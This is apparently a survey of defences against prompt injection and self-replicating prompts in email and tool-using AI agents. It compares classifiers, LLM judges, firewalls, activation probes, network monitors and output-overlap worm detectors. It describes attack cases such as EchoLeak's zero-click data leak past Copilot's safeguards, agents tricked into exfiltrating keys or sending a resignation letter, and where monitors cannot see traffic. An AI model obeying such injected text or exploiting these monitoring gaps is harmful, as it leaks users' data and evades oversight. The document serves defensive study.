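In *MCP-Guard*, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured how long inspection takes. Their proxy applies pattern rules, then a trained classifier, and finally a language model. They tested it on 20% of a set of 2,153 hostile and 3,105 harmless items. The false-positive rates below follow from their reported accuracy and detection rates.

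| Checks used | Average time | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 1.8 ms | 39% | about 1% |
| Rules and classifier | 49 ms | 94% | about 3% |
| Rules, classifier and language model (average of eight models) | 456 ms | 98% | about 17% |

The full check took 91 ms with Llama 3 8B but almost two seconds with DeepSeek's chat model, which is too slow for Copilot Studio's deadline. Several of the eight models were small and weak, so a well-chosen one would probably do better than the 17% average. But the harmless items were tool descriptions, which resemble one another far more than ordinary emails do, so results on email could be worse.

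### What the firewalls stopped, and what they cost

Detection rates don't measure whether the agent can still do its job. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Indirect Prompt Injections* by placing two "firewalls" between an agent and its tools. Each firewall is a language model that knows the user's task. The Minimizer removes information the task doesn't require from tool calls. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads it.

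In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, attacks on a GPT-4o agent without a defence succeeded 58% of the time. The Minimizer reduced this to 18%, mostly by stopping the agent from leaking private data. The Sanitizer reduced it to zero. An attack counted as successful if the agent followed the injected instructions, so these results don't measure whether hostile text reached another agent.

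The Sanitizer also lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83% to 74%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it flagged no harmless results, which seems inconsistent with this drop. They examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly and attributed two of the failures to the Sanitizer and seven to the agent's own mistakes. Both completion rates varied by more than five percentage points, so part of the drop may be chance. Using both firewalls lowered completion to 58% without further improving security on this benchmark.

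Other recent tests found larger losses. *VeriGrey* (2026) ran a classifier over every tool result, and *AutoDojo* (2026) tried two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The figures below are for tasks without an attack.

| Study | Check | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Sanitizer | 83% | 74% |
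| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Minimizer | 83% | 70% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Injection detector | 83% | 41% |
| *VeriGrey* | Classifier on tool results | 85% | 50% |
| *VeriGrey* | List of permitted tools, chosen before the task | 85% | 82% |
| *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard | 47% | 25% |
| *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | ProtectAI | 47% | 2% |

Detectors can do this much damage because a single task may need many tool results. Suppose a detector blocks 5% of harmless results and a task needs ten of them. If the errors are independent, all ten get through with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A false-positive rate that seems tolerable for single messages can therefore cause about 40% of such tasks to fail. Removing only the suspicious passage, as the Sanitizer does, loses less than blocking the whole result.

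The permitted-tools list in *VeriGrey* did little harm because the agent could predict which tools it would need. An assistant that has to read its mail before deciding what to do may not be able to predict this. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the newer benchmark, found that a similar list blocked much legitimate work there. A defence that fixed the agent's whole plan in advance stopped every attack on the fully open-ended tasks, but the agent completed none of those tasks.

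Results for the same defence can vary widely between tests. CaMeL allows a value such as a recipient or an amount only if it comes from a trusted source. Agents using CaMeL completed 54% of harmless tasks in the results that Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite, but 13% in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tested agents connected to MCP servers and used its own CaMeL policies. In the same test, agents completed 98% of harmless tasks with a defence that removed injected text from tool results. A company would need to test any of these defences on its own agents' tasks before relying on the published figures.

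Rewriting also takes computing time. The Sanitizer generated 2.7 times as much text as an undefended agent, presumably because it writes out every result again. It still finished banking and Slack tasks in 40% of the time that CaMeL needed. It is also less secure than the zero suggests. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, 30% succeeded. Fixed texts that passed the instructions off as harmless information accounted for 12.5 percentage points, and attacks that a model refined against the Sanitizer added the other 17.5.

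### What stays hidden from a network monitor

A company can install a network monitor without changing its agents, but encryption limits what the monitor can read. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) simulated MCP traffic and found that network sensors could read only addresses, timing and the opening of each encrypted connection. When a proxy decrypted the traffic, the sensors could read the tool calls too, including commands and file paths.

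Reading the calls didn't help much by itself. Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector, raised no useful alerts with 44,236 standard rules, whether or not the proxy decrypted the traffic. The simulated MCP traffic contained no real attack, so there was nothing to detect, although Sohail treats the result as a gap in detection. More worryingly, none of the rules covers MCP, so the company would have to write its own.

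Purpose-built monitors can do better. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ShieldNet, which decrypts agents' network traffic and uses a small language model trained to recognise attacks in it. They tested it on tools containing hidden malicious code. In one case, a user asked for the time in India, and the tool gave the right answer while its code repeatedly queried another device on the network. A monitor that reads only the tool's inputs and outputs cannot see these queries, and two such monitors based on GPT models found almost none of the attacks. ShieldNet flagged only 0.8% of harmless traffic recordings and scored 0.995 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines detection rate and precision. It made each interaction take 21% longer.

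Without decryption, ShieldNet's false-positive rate per tool rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, because harmless encrypted traffic looked like stolen data leaving the network. Even the good results may overstate its accuracy, because each malicious script sent a small signal to confirm that it had run, and the model may have partly learned to recognise these signals. The trace of the time-zone case still contains signals of this type. The tests also didn't cover injected emails, which can make an agent misuse a legitimate mail tool.

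Even after decryption, a monitor that searches only a message's plain text will miss documents inside attachments and words in pictures, which an agent may be able to read. The monitor has to open files and recognise text in images, which takes extra time.

Some traffic never reaches the network. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that an MCP server can run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it directly. A network gateway can't detect these messages, though it may detect what the server does next. A monitor on Alice's computer is needed to catch them.

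Hosted agents create the opposite problem, because their traffic starts outside the company. BeyondMachines describes a demonstration in which a hostile email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent take data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, with no visible sign to the user, so a monitor at the edge of the victim's company network would have had nothing to inspect. The company would need the provider to supply logs or a check before each tool call, as Copilot Studio does.

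A company mail gateway, which filters incoming and outgoing mail, has similar gaps. An agent can connect directly to a mailbox through the provider's programming interface (API), so the gateway handles the original email but not what the agent does with it. A message from Alice's assistant to a colleague may stay inside the mail provider and never reach the gateway, even though colleagues with the same assistant are easy targets for self-replicating text. Slack messages, personal accounts and shared documents also bypass the gateway. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an attack in which a file in the victim's Google Drive made ChatGPT respond to a request to summarise a meeting by searching for secret access keys and sending them to an outside server.

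### Which placement catches which event

For a company worried mainly about spread, the tool call and the finished outgoing message seem the best places to start monitoring. A check on the call can stop the harm, and a check on the message can find hostile text even if the mail program added it rather than the agent. Inspecting the model's input becomes more worthwhile as agents read from more channels, if false alarms don't block too much ordinary work.

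| Placement | Hostile text arrives | The agent obeys it | The agent passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or chat service | Yes, on that service only | No | Only if it also checks outgoing messages |
| Indexing or memory writing | Yes, if the agent stores the text | Sometimes, when the agent saves a hostile note | No |
| Model's input | Yes, from any channel | No | No |
| Proposed tool call | Only if the monitor also checks tool results | Yes, before the action | Yes, if the agent sends through a tool |
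| Finished outgoing message | No | Only if the harm is in the message | Yes, including quoted text |
| Network exit | Rarely | Yes, if the action uses the company's network | Sometimes, if it can decrypt the message |

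## Checking incoming messages

A monitor that checks the club's email before Alice's assistant acts on it has little evidence besides the text. There are five main methods for checking a message. The monitor can run the fast ones on every message and save the slow ones for doubtful cases.

| Method | Input | Output | Training data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The raw email and its attachments | Plain text, with a note of anything hidden | None | Short for text, longer for images |
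| Pattern rules | Plain text | The rules that matched | None, since people write the rules | About 2 ms |
| Small classifier | A segment of text | A score | Texts labelled hostile or harmless | About 50 ms |
| Language model as judge | The message, often with the user's request | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | None beyond the model's own training | 0.1 to 2 seconds |
| Activation detector | Numbers from inside the agent's model | A score | Activations recorded with and without injections | Little, once the model has read the email |

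The delays for rules, classifiers and judges come from Xing and colleagues' tests of their proxy. These delays are a rough guide, since they depend on hardware and message length.

### Why ordinary email looks suspicious

A request is weak evidence that an email is hostile. Colleagues often ask each other to forward attachments, send reports and delete old versions, and an attacker may want an agent to do the same things. If every hostile email and half of all harmless emails contain a request, finding a request only doubles the odds that an email is hostile.

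A detector that seems tolerable on other text can be useless on email. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a language model that judged whether text contained a prompt injection. With one set of instructions, the model wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless items overall, but 91.1% of harmless emails.

Careful tuning can avoid this. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper on a public contest to attack an email assistant, reran the contest's detectors on 1,000 real Enron emails. A text classifier flagged none of them, a judge flagged 5.0%, and two activation detectors flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. Together they flagged 10%, less than the sum of their rates because some errors overlapped.

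False alarms tend to come from text that resembles instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 5.7% false-positive rate for a combination of defences on harmless retrieved text, and most of the errors involved material such as technical documentation. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out that a detector may do well in tests on attacks and bland harmless text but still block realistic messages that happen to contain an attacker's vocabulary.

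### Making hidden text visible

An attacker may hide an instruction from Alice while leaving it readable to her assistant. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, gives white text on a white background and non-printing characters as examples. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add encoded text. Normalisation undoes such tricks before the other checks run:

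1. The monitor decodes the email and its attachments, and reads any text in images.
2. It works out which text Alice would see and compares this with the text her assistant would receive.
3. It removes or marks characters that don't print, and replaces lookalike characters with ordinary ones.
4. It passes the cleaned text to the other checks, with a note of anything it found hidden.

If the club had used white text for its line about tulips, step 2 would find it. Newsletters often contain hidden text for harmless reasons, such as the preview shown beside the subject in an inbox, so this wouldn't prove the line hostile. Hidden instructions to the reader are much more suspicious.

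The assistant should receive the cleaned text too. Otherwise the monitor may approve one version of the email while the model reads another.

Normalisation fails when the model can read an encoding that the monitor doesn't handle. It also doesn't help detect instructions that are written openly, and Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule flags text that matches a known form, such as a phrase telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions. Rules are fast, and an administrator can see why a rule fired. But an attacker can avoid a match by rewording or translating the text. Rules alone missed most of the hostile items in Xing and colleagues' tests.

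Rules may be most useful once an outbreak has begun. An administrator with one confirmed hostile email can write a rule that matches a passage in it and search every mailbox for exact copies.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from many examples labelled hostile or harmless, so it can recognise hostile wording that no rule covers. Several classifiers are free to download, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters and is much smaller than the agent's own model. ProtectAI and Deepset have released similar classifiers, both built on a small language model called DeBERTa.

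Such a classifier can read only a limited length at once, so the monitor cuts a long email into segments. The classifier scores each segment, and the monitor flags the email if the highest score passes a threshold. Each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm, as each additional tool result does for an agent. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless segments would flag about 10% of harmless emails with 20 segments, assuming independent errors. Long threads with a lot of quoted text will therefore cause more false alarms than short notes.

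A false alarm can also remove more than the suspicious line. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up that runs Prompt Guard 2 on each new tool response and replaces the whole of any flagged response with a notice. If this happened to the club's email, Alice's assistant would lose the date of the meeting along with the line about tulips.

Measured error rates for the same classifier vary widely. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) tested three classifiers on 15 injections and 20 harmless inputs. *When Benchmarks Lie* used a much larger collection, chosen to evaluate detectors on text unlike their training data.

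| Classifier | Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* | 14 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| ProtectAI v2 | *When Benchmarks Lie* | 8% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* | 15 of 15 | 6 of 20 |
| Deepset v2 | *When Benchmarks Lie* | 99.8% | 82.4% |

Meta's Prompt Guard caught 11 of the 15 injections in the smaller test. Deepset's classifier caught almost every injection in both tests, but only by also flagging a lot of harmless text.

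ProtectAI's classifier did even worse on web pages. In *MUZZLE* (2026), a study of attacks on web-browsing agents, version 2 flagged more than 98% of harmless page content. This may help explain why agents in *AutoDojo* completed only 2% of their tasks behind ProtectAI's filter. Some other detectors in *MUZZLE*, including Prompt Guard 2, missed most attacks inside a full page but caught up to 60% when given the attack text alone. That is a good reason to score short segments, despite the extra false alarms.

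This is partly because classifiers recognise text that resembles their training data. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 and version 2 of ProtectAI's classifier both flagged all three explicit jailbreak texts, but neither flagged any of 19 bundles of test material for agents. Of five further attack examples, Prompt Guard 2 flagged none and ProtectAI's classifier flagged three. These samples are far too small to give a detection rate, but the results fit those of the larger study.

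*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also warns about the limits of published scores. The best classifier it reviews, PromptSentinel-X, reached 98.5% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate on 465 test items. Those items came from the same collection as its training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a company's mail.

Some filters don't learn from examples of attacks. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) includes two that measure perplexity, which is how poorly a small language model such as GPT-2 predicts a text. These filters might catch the gibberish that some automated attacks produce, but a politely worded malicious request would have low perplexity.

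### Prompt Shields and the supply of examples

Prompt Shields is Microsoft's commercial classifier for hostile input, including injections in outside content. Microsoft trains it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. A developer sends text to it through an API. If it detects an attack, the developer's application must block the text or take other action. Alerts can also appear in Microsoft's Defender portal, where security staff can compare them with other incidents.

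In 2025 Microsoft added Spotlighting to Prompt Shields. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The application can put markers around the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode all of it. Microsoft claims that Prompt Shields produces fewer false positives because it uses context. Its 2025 account gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or delay, so a company would have to measure these on its own mail.

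Any such classifier needs realistic attacks to learn from. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, argues that good examples are scarce because injections can involve almost any topic, tone or language.

Automated attackers could supply more examples of malicious messages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained against its own browser agent. In one case, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and says the attacks also reveal ways to improve monitoring.

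### A language model as judge

A second language model can judge whether a message contains an injection. It needs no special training and can handle unfamiliar wording. It can also check whether the email's instructions relate to Alice's request. However, it adds delay and cost, and the message it is checking may manipulate it too.

A judge's error rates depend heavily on its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* tried four sets of instructions on the same 10,054 items. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives. The instructions with the 93% detection rate told the judge to act as a security analyst, and they made it flag nearly all harmless emails.

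Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured this effect across 11 models and 10 system prompts. Each model played an email agent that had to decide whether to follow the links in a message or block it. The 2,000 synthetic emails were half harmless and half phishing. The phishing emails were meant to fool people, so the rates don't carry over to prompt injection, but the same trade-off applies to any judge. These are the averages for the six basic prompts:

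| System prompt | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 93% | 57% |
| Balanced | 70% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 63% | 32% |
| Helpful | 60% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 57% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 45% | 26% |

A prompt that put security first caught twice as many phishing emails as one that put efficiency first, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless mail. The two rates don't always rise together, since the "helpful" prompt caught fewer phishing emails than the balanced one and blocked more harmless mail. Results for individual models varied even more across prompts than the averages did. GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1% of phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another.

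More warnings don't necessarily improve detection. A security-minded system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate from 52.8% to 98.5%, but the rate fell to 85.7% when Litvak also added a security-minded instruction to each message.

Litvak then wrote prompts that focused on whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links. With one of these prompts, GPT-4o-mini detected 93.7% of phishing emails at a false-positive rate of 3.8%. But 98.4% of the harmless emails in the benchmark had matching domains, which made this clue unusually reliable. On 100 harmless emails without matching domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. GPT-4o-mini also detected only 30.1% of phishing emails whose domains did match.

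The specific clue also lowered detection in models that were already cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. Litvak counts this as a loss, but Haiku had blocked 81% of harmless mail under the basic prompts, so some drop in detection was probably worth accepting.

Editing the judge's instructions can change both of its error rates, so a company should measure them again after each edit. The harmless messages in that test should come from the company's own mail and include shared documents, calendar invitations and other messages that link to outside services.

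### Reading the agent's activations

Activation detectors measure how an email affects the agent's model rather than analyzing its wording. Microsoft's TaskTracker, for example, records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) after the user's request and again after it reads the outside text. A small classifier then examines the difference. If Alice has asked for a summary, an ordinary email should leave the model preparing one, whereas an injection should push the activations towards some other task.

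A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, can work better than a judge. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe detected 68.2% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the best usable judge detected 46.0% at the same rate. But a probe needs access to the internals of the agent's model, which a company that uses the model through an API normally doesn't have. The model must also read the hostile text before the probe can detect it, so the agent has to wait for the result before it acts.

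Published results may overstate how well probes detect injections. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), the usual test takes its harmless examples from conversations that contain an attack, at moments before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. A probe can then score well by learning some other difference between those moments and the moment of the injection. In use, it would raise false alarms on harmless content that shares the feature it learned. A better test would include many conversations with no attack.

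False alarms matter less if the probe is only used to select messages for a slower detector to check. Each false alarm then leads to an extra check, and Alice's mail still gets through.

### Attacks on real email agents

Most of these tests used collections of text. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) instead attacked 63 working email agent applications. They ran the applications with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ten public email services, using their own accounts and synthetic mail.

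In controlled trials on four agent frameworks, existing attacks that openly tell the agent to abandon its task succeeded 4.6–8.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues then tried an attack written specifically for email agents, without any such open instruction, and it succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (74%). It eventually took over all 63 applications with every model, in fewer than two attempts on average.

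Explicit takeover instructions are therefore a poor test of an email agent. A company that tested only with them might conclude that its agents resist more than nine attacks in ten. Such instructions are probably a poor test of a monitor too, since rules and classifiers recognise them most easily.

Wu and colleagues ran 120 emails containing their attack through four popular spam and phishing classifiers, which flagged between 5.0% and 9.2% of them. These classifiers are built for a different purpose, and the test included no harmless mail, so it couldn't measure false positives. The researchers also tried three detectors based on language models, but these barely helped, and the attack still succeeded 70–71% of the time with each one. Those figures aren't detection rates, because a detector that flagged an email only added a warning to the agent's input, which the agent could ignore.

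Checks on the agent's behaviour worked better. Limiting tool calls to those the user's task required reduced the attack's success rate to 27%, and reviewing the agent's reasoning and proposed action reduced it to 38%. A check that Wu and colleagues designed specifically for this attack stopped all 480 attempts, but it may do little against other attacks.

Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors, of which 22 acknowledged it. The vulnerabilities were still open when they published.

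### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows how an incoming filter can fail in a product many companies already use. Copilot can draw on an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never opened it or clicked on anything. When the employee later asked a question and Copilot retrieved the email, Copilot followed the instructions inside and leaked data to the attacker.

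Microsoft used a classifier to keep injections away from Copilot's model. Ravia, one of the discoverers, says the email got past it easily because its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee. He thinks such an email is inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible. He doesn't say whether this classifier was the one Microsoft sells as Prompt Shields.

Several later safeguards also failed. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from elsewhere. Copilot normally mentioned the emails behind an answer, but the text of this email stopped it from doing so.

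Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed in June. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while Matsuoka notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and SecurityWeek reports that customers didn't need to do anything.

Reddy and Gujral, who studied the case from outside, write that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming external content. The patches also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in certain contexts, but Copilot may then ignore an outside email that the employee needs.

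Ravia suggests a different warning sign. The email came from outside the company and told the model to use the company's internal information. A monitor on the model's input could look for that combination even when the request sounds ordinary, but it would need to know where each piece of text came from.

Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past its detectors, so it tries to limit the damage they can do. It restricts the data that Copilot can reach, blocks known ways of leaking data, and asks the user to approve some actions. In Outlook, for instance, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it, which helps only if the user reads the draft carefully.

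## Comparing outgoing messages with what the agent has read

A monitor that checks Alice's reply to Bob can compare it with the emails her assistant has read, which an incoming filter cannot do. If the assistant copies the club's line about tulips into the reply, the line appears in both texts. A self-replicating prompt must reappear in the agent's output to spread, whatever harm it is designed to cause. Unusual overlap between input and output is therefore evidence of spread, and the monitor can find it without recognising the attack.

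The comparison only helps against injections that make the agent copy their text into outgoing messages. An injection that makes an agent leak a file may leave none of its wording in those messages.

### Worm detectors of the early 2000s

Wang, Cretu and Stolfo (2006), in *Anomalous Payload-Based Worm Detection and Signature Generation*, compared servers' incoming and outgoing data to detect computer worms such as Code Red, which spread between web servers. A newly infected server sends other servers much the same data that infected it. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop a worm at its first attempt to spread, whereas many detectors at the time detected a worm only after a machine had started scanning the network for victims or the same data had turned up many times.

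Wang and colleagues' detector, PAYL, first learns which byte values normally occur in a site's traffic, with separate models for each service and packet length. It keeps a list of suspicious incoming packets, which are those that differ too much from the normal pattern. It then compares each unusual outgoing packet with the listed packets that arrived for the same service, and blocks or delays it if it finds a close match. Comparing all outgoing traffic with all incoming traffic would have needed far more storage and time, and the researchers expected it to cause many false alarms.

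They tried three ways of comparing packets:

- exact equality;
- the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of characters that both packets contain;
- the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

The second and third methods give a score of

similarity = 2C ÷ (L₁ + L₂)

where C is the length of the shared part and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two packets. Identical packets score 1.

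To test PAYL, Wang and colleagues infected unpatched Windows machines with Code Red and Code Red II, and added the recorded traffic to a day's data from each of three sites. Exact equality missed both worms because their data was divided into packets differently when it left a machine than when it arrived. Code Red II arrived in packets of 1,448, 1,448 and 922 bytes and left in packets of 1,460, 1,460 and 898. With a threshold of 0.5, the two looser measures detected both worms' spread with no false alerts, even though the researchers had deliberately made PAYL so oversensitive that harmless packets filled its list of suspects.

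Defenders could also use the part that two packets shared as a filter signature elsewhere. The signatures from this test blocked no normal packets at any of the three sites. Similarly, the passage that appears in both the club's email and Alice's reply could become a pattern rule for email.

Email is a harder case than web traffic, though. A web server rarely sends requests to other web servers, and one of the three sites sent none in the original data. Wang and colleagues added web requests from other computers and repeated the test, and still had no false alerts, but those requests had no reason to repeat what the server had received. An email assistant sends messages all day, and many of them legitimately repeat earlier mail. Wang and colleagues warned that services which normally forward data could look like worms.

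Delay also makes this comparison harder. Code Red spread as soon as it infected a machine, so PAYL needed to store only the last five or ten suspicious payloads. A worm that waited longer could spread after its payload had dropped off the list. The club's email could do the same, since it may sit in Alice's index for weeks before her assistant retrieves it.

### How the Virtual Donkey works

Cohen and colleagues avoid the need for a long memory by putting the monitor inside the mail application, where it can see exactly what the model has just read. Their Virtual Donkey, which takes its name from a weapon in the video game *Worms*, runs each time the model writes an email:

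1. The application gives the monitor the draft and every email in the model's input, including the one that Alice is answering.
2. The monitor splits the texts into tokens.
3. It compares the draft with each input email separately, using three measures of overlap: BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L.
4. It keeps the highest score on each measure. Ten input emails produce ten BLEU scores, for example, and the monitor keeps only the largest.
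5. A logistic regression combines the three remaining scores into one probability that the draft contains a self-replicating prompt.
6. If the probability passes a threshold, the application warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft.

The logistic regression in step 5 computes

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bB + cM + dR))

where B, M and R are the highest BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores. The monitor learns the numbers a, b, c and d from example drafts labelled hostile or harmless.

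The check keeps the highest score because a worm needs only one hostile email in the input, and an average would dilute that email's score with those of nine harmless ones. But each additional email adds another chance of an accidental match. Step 6 also assumes that somebody will read the warning. If an agent sends mail by itself, the application would have to hold the draft until a person looked at it.

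The monitor reuses a draft that the application has already produced, so it doesn't need a second language model to act as a judge. Cohen and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost and delay of running one, and they wanted a method that didn't depend on recognising known jailbreaks.

### The three measures of overlap

Researchers developed BLEU and METEOR to grade machine translations and ROUGE-L to grade summaries. All three scores range from 0 to 1. In the definitions below, the source is an email the assistant read, and the draft is what it wrote.

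**BLEU** counts matching runs of words. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it finds the share of the draft's runs that also occur in the source. It then combines the four shares p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP penalizes drafts shorter than the source and equals 1 for longer drafts. BLEU counts only exact matches, so changing one word in the middle of a copied sentence breaks several of the longer runs.

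**METEOR** matches single words and can also match words with the same stem or meaning. If P is the share of the draft's words that match and R is the share of the source's words that match, the original version of the measure is

METEOR = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P) × (1 − ½(k ÷ m)³)

where m is the number of matched words and k is the number of unbroken groups they form. The first part gives R much more weight than P, so a draft that reproduces most of the source scores high even if it contains a lot of other text. The second part reduces the score when the matches are scattered, by up to half.

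**ROUGE-L** uses the longest common subsequence of words. If the subsequence has C words, then P is C divided by the length of the draft, R is C divided by the length of the source, and the score is

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 2C ÷ (draft length + source length)

This is the formula that Wang and colleagues used for packets, with words in place of characters.

Suppose the club sends Alice an email of only 20 words, and her assistant later writes one of three drafts.

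| Draft | Length | Words shared in order | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that repeats most of the club's email | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reply | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Forward that Alice asked for, with a short note | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first draft and let the ordinary reply through, but it would also wrongly flag the forward. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the forward scores higher than the reply that spreads the hostile text.

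The score also depends on how much of the source is hostile. If the line about tulips takes up 20 words of a 200-word newsletter, an 80-word reply that repeats only that line scores 40 ÷ 280, or 0.14, barely higher than the ordinary reply's score. A monitor can avoid this problem by comparing short passages instead of whole emails. It can also look for any long unbroken run of shared words, as PAYL did with substrings, because two people rarely write the same 20 words in a row by accident.

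### Results on the original worm

Cohen and colleagues tested the Virtual Donkey on mailboxes from 100 Enron employees, each with 50 received and 50 sent emails. A model wrote a reply to every received email twice, once with 10 retrieved emails in its input and once with 9 retrieved emails and the worm. This produced 10,000 drafts, half of them labelled hostile. The researchers trained the Virtual Donkey on 70% of the drafts and tested it on the rest.

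With its threshold adjusted to catch every hostile draft, the monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.015, or about one false alarm in 66 harmless drafts. At the default threshold of 0.5, it also caught every hostile draft, but the false-positive rate was 0.028.

One measure would have been enough. With the threshold again adjusted to catch everything, the false-positive rates were:

| Measures used | False-positive rate |
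|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.012 |
| BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L | 0.015 |
| BLEU | 0.017 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.131 |

About 1,500 of the test drafts were harmless, so the gap between METEOR and the full set of measures is only four or five false alarms and could be chance. ROUGE-L was clearly worse. Adding BLEU to either of the other measures did not change the rates. The type of classifier hardly mattered, since naive Bayes produced the same rates as logistic regression once its threshold was adjusted.

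The test was easier than real use in several ways. The hostile text was more than a hundred words long and included an instruction to write it out twice, which produces a lot of overlap. All of the harmless drafts were replies, so the test didn't measure what happens when a user asks the assistant to forward an email. The scores seem to come only from the 10 retrieved emails and not from the email being answered, although the finished monitor compares the draft with that one too. A reply is especially likely to repeat words from the email it answers, so the false-positive rate in real use could be higher.

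### Results on new worms and new mail

The monitor might have learned to detect only the worm it was trained on, so Cohen and colleagues also tested it on three new payloads, 20 other jailbreaks, and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. Each test set had 3,000 drafts, half of them labelled hostile. The payload and jailbreak tests used mail from Enron employees outside the training set.

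They summarised the results by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hostile draft scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The AUC ranges below cover different combinations of the three measures. The other columns are for all three together.

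| Test | AUC | Detection rate, threshold 0.5 | False-positive rate, threshold 0.5 | False-positive rate when everything is caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm | 0.99–1.00 | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: cowboy persona | 0.99–1.00 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload: phishing link | 0.99–1.00 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload: shop advertising | 0.99–1.00 | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 other jailbreaks | 0.96–1.00 | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
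| Clinton emails | 0.79–0.97 | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The poor results in the last column are probably due more to the labels than to the monitor. In the advertising test, the default threshold missed only one or two of 1,500 hostile drafts, but catching those as well meant flagging nearly nine in ten harmless drafts. Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft hostile whenever the worm email was in the input, whether or not the model copied it. The missed drafts may therefore be ordinary replies that don't contain the worm, in which case missing them did no harm.

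The same results show why a high AUC can be misleading. AUC weights all pairs of hostile and harmless drafts equally, so a few hostile drafts with very low scores hardly affect it. But to catch every hostile draft, a company would have to set the threshold so low that the monitor flagged too many harmless ones to be usable. The company should choose a threshold based on the rates at which the monitor misses hostile drafts and flags harmless ones, preferably counting as hostile only the drafts that really contain hostile text.

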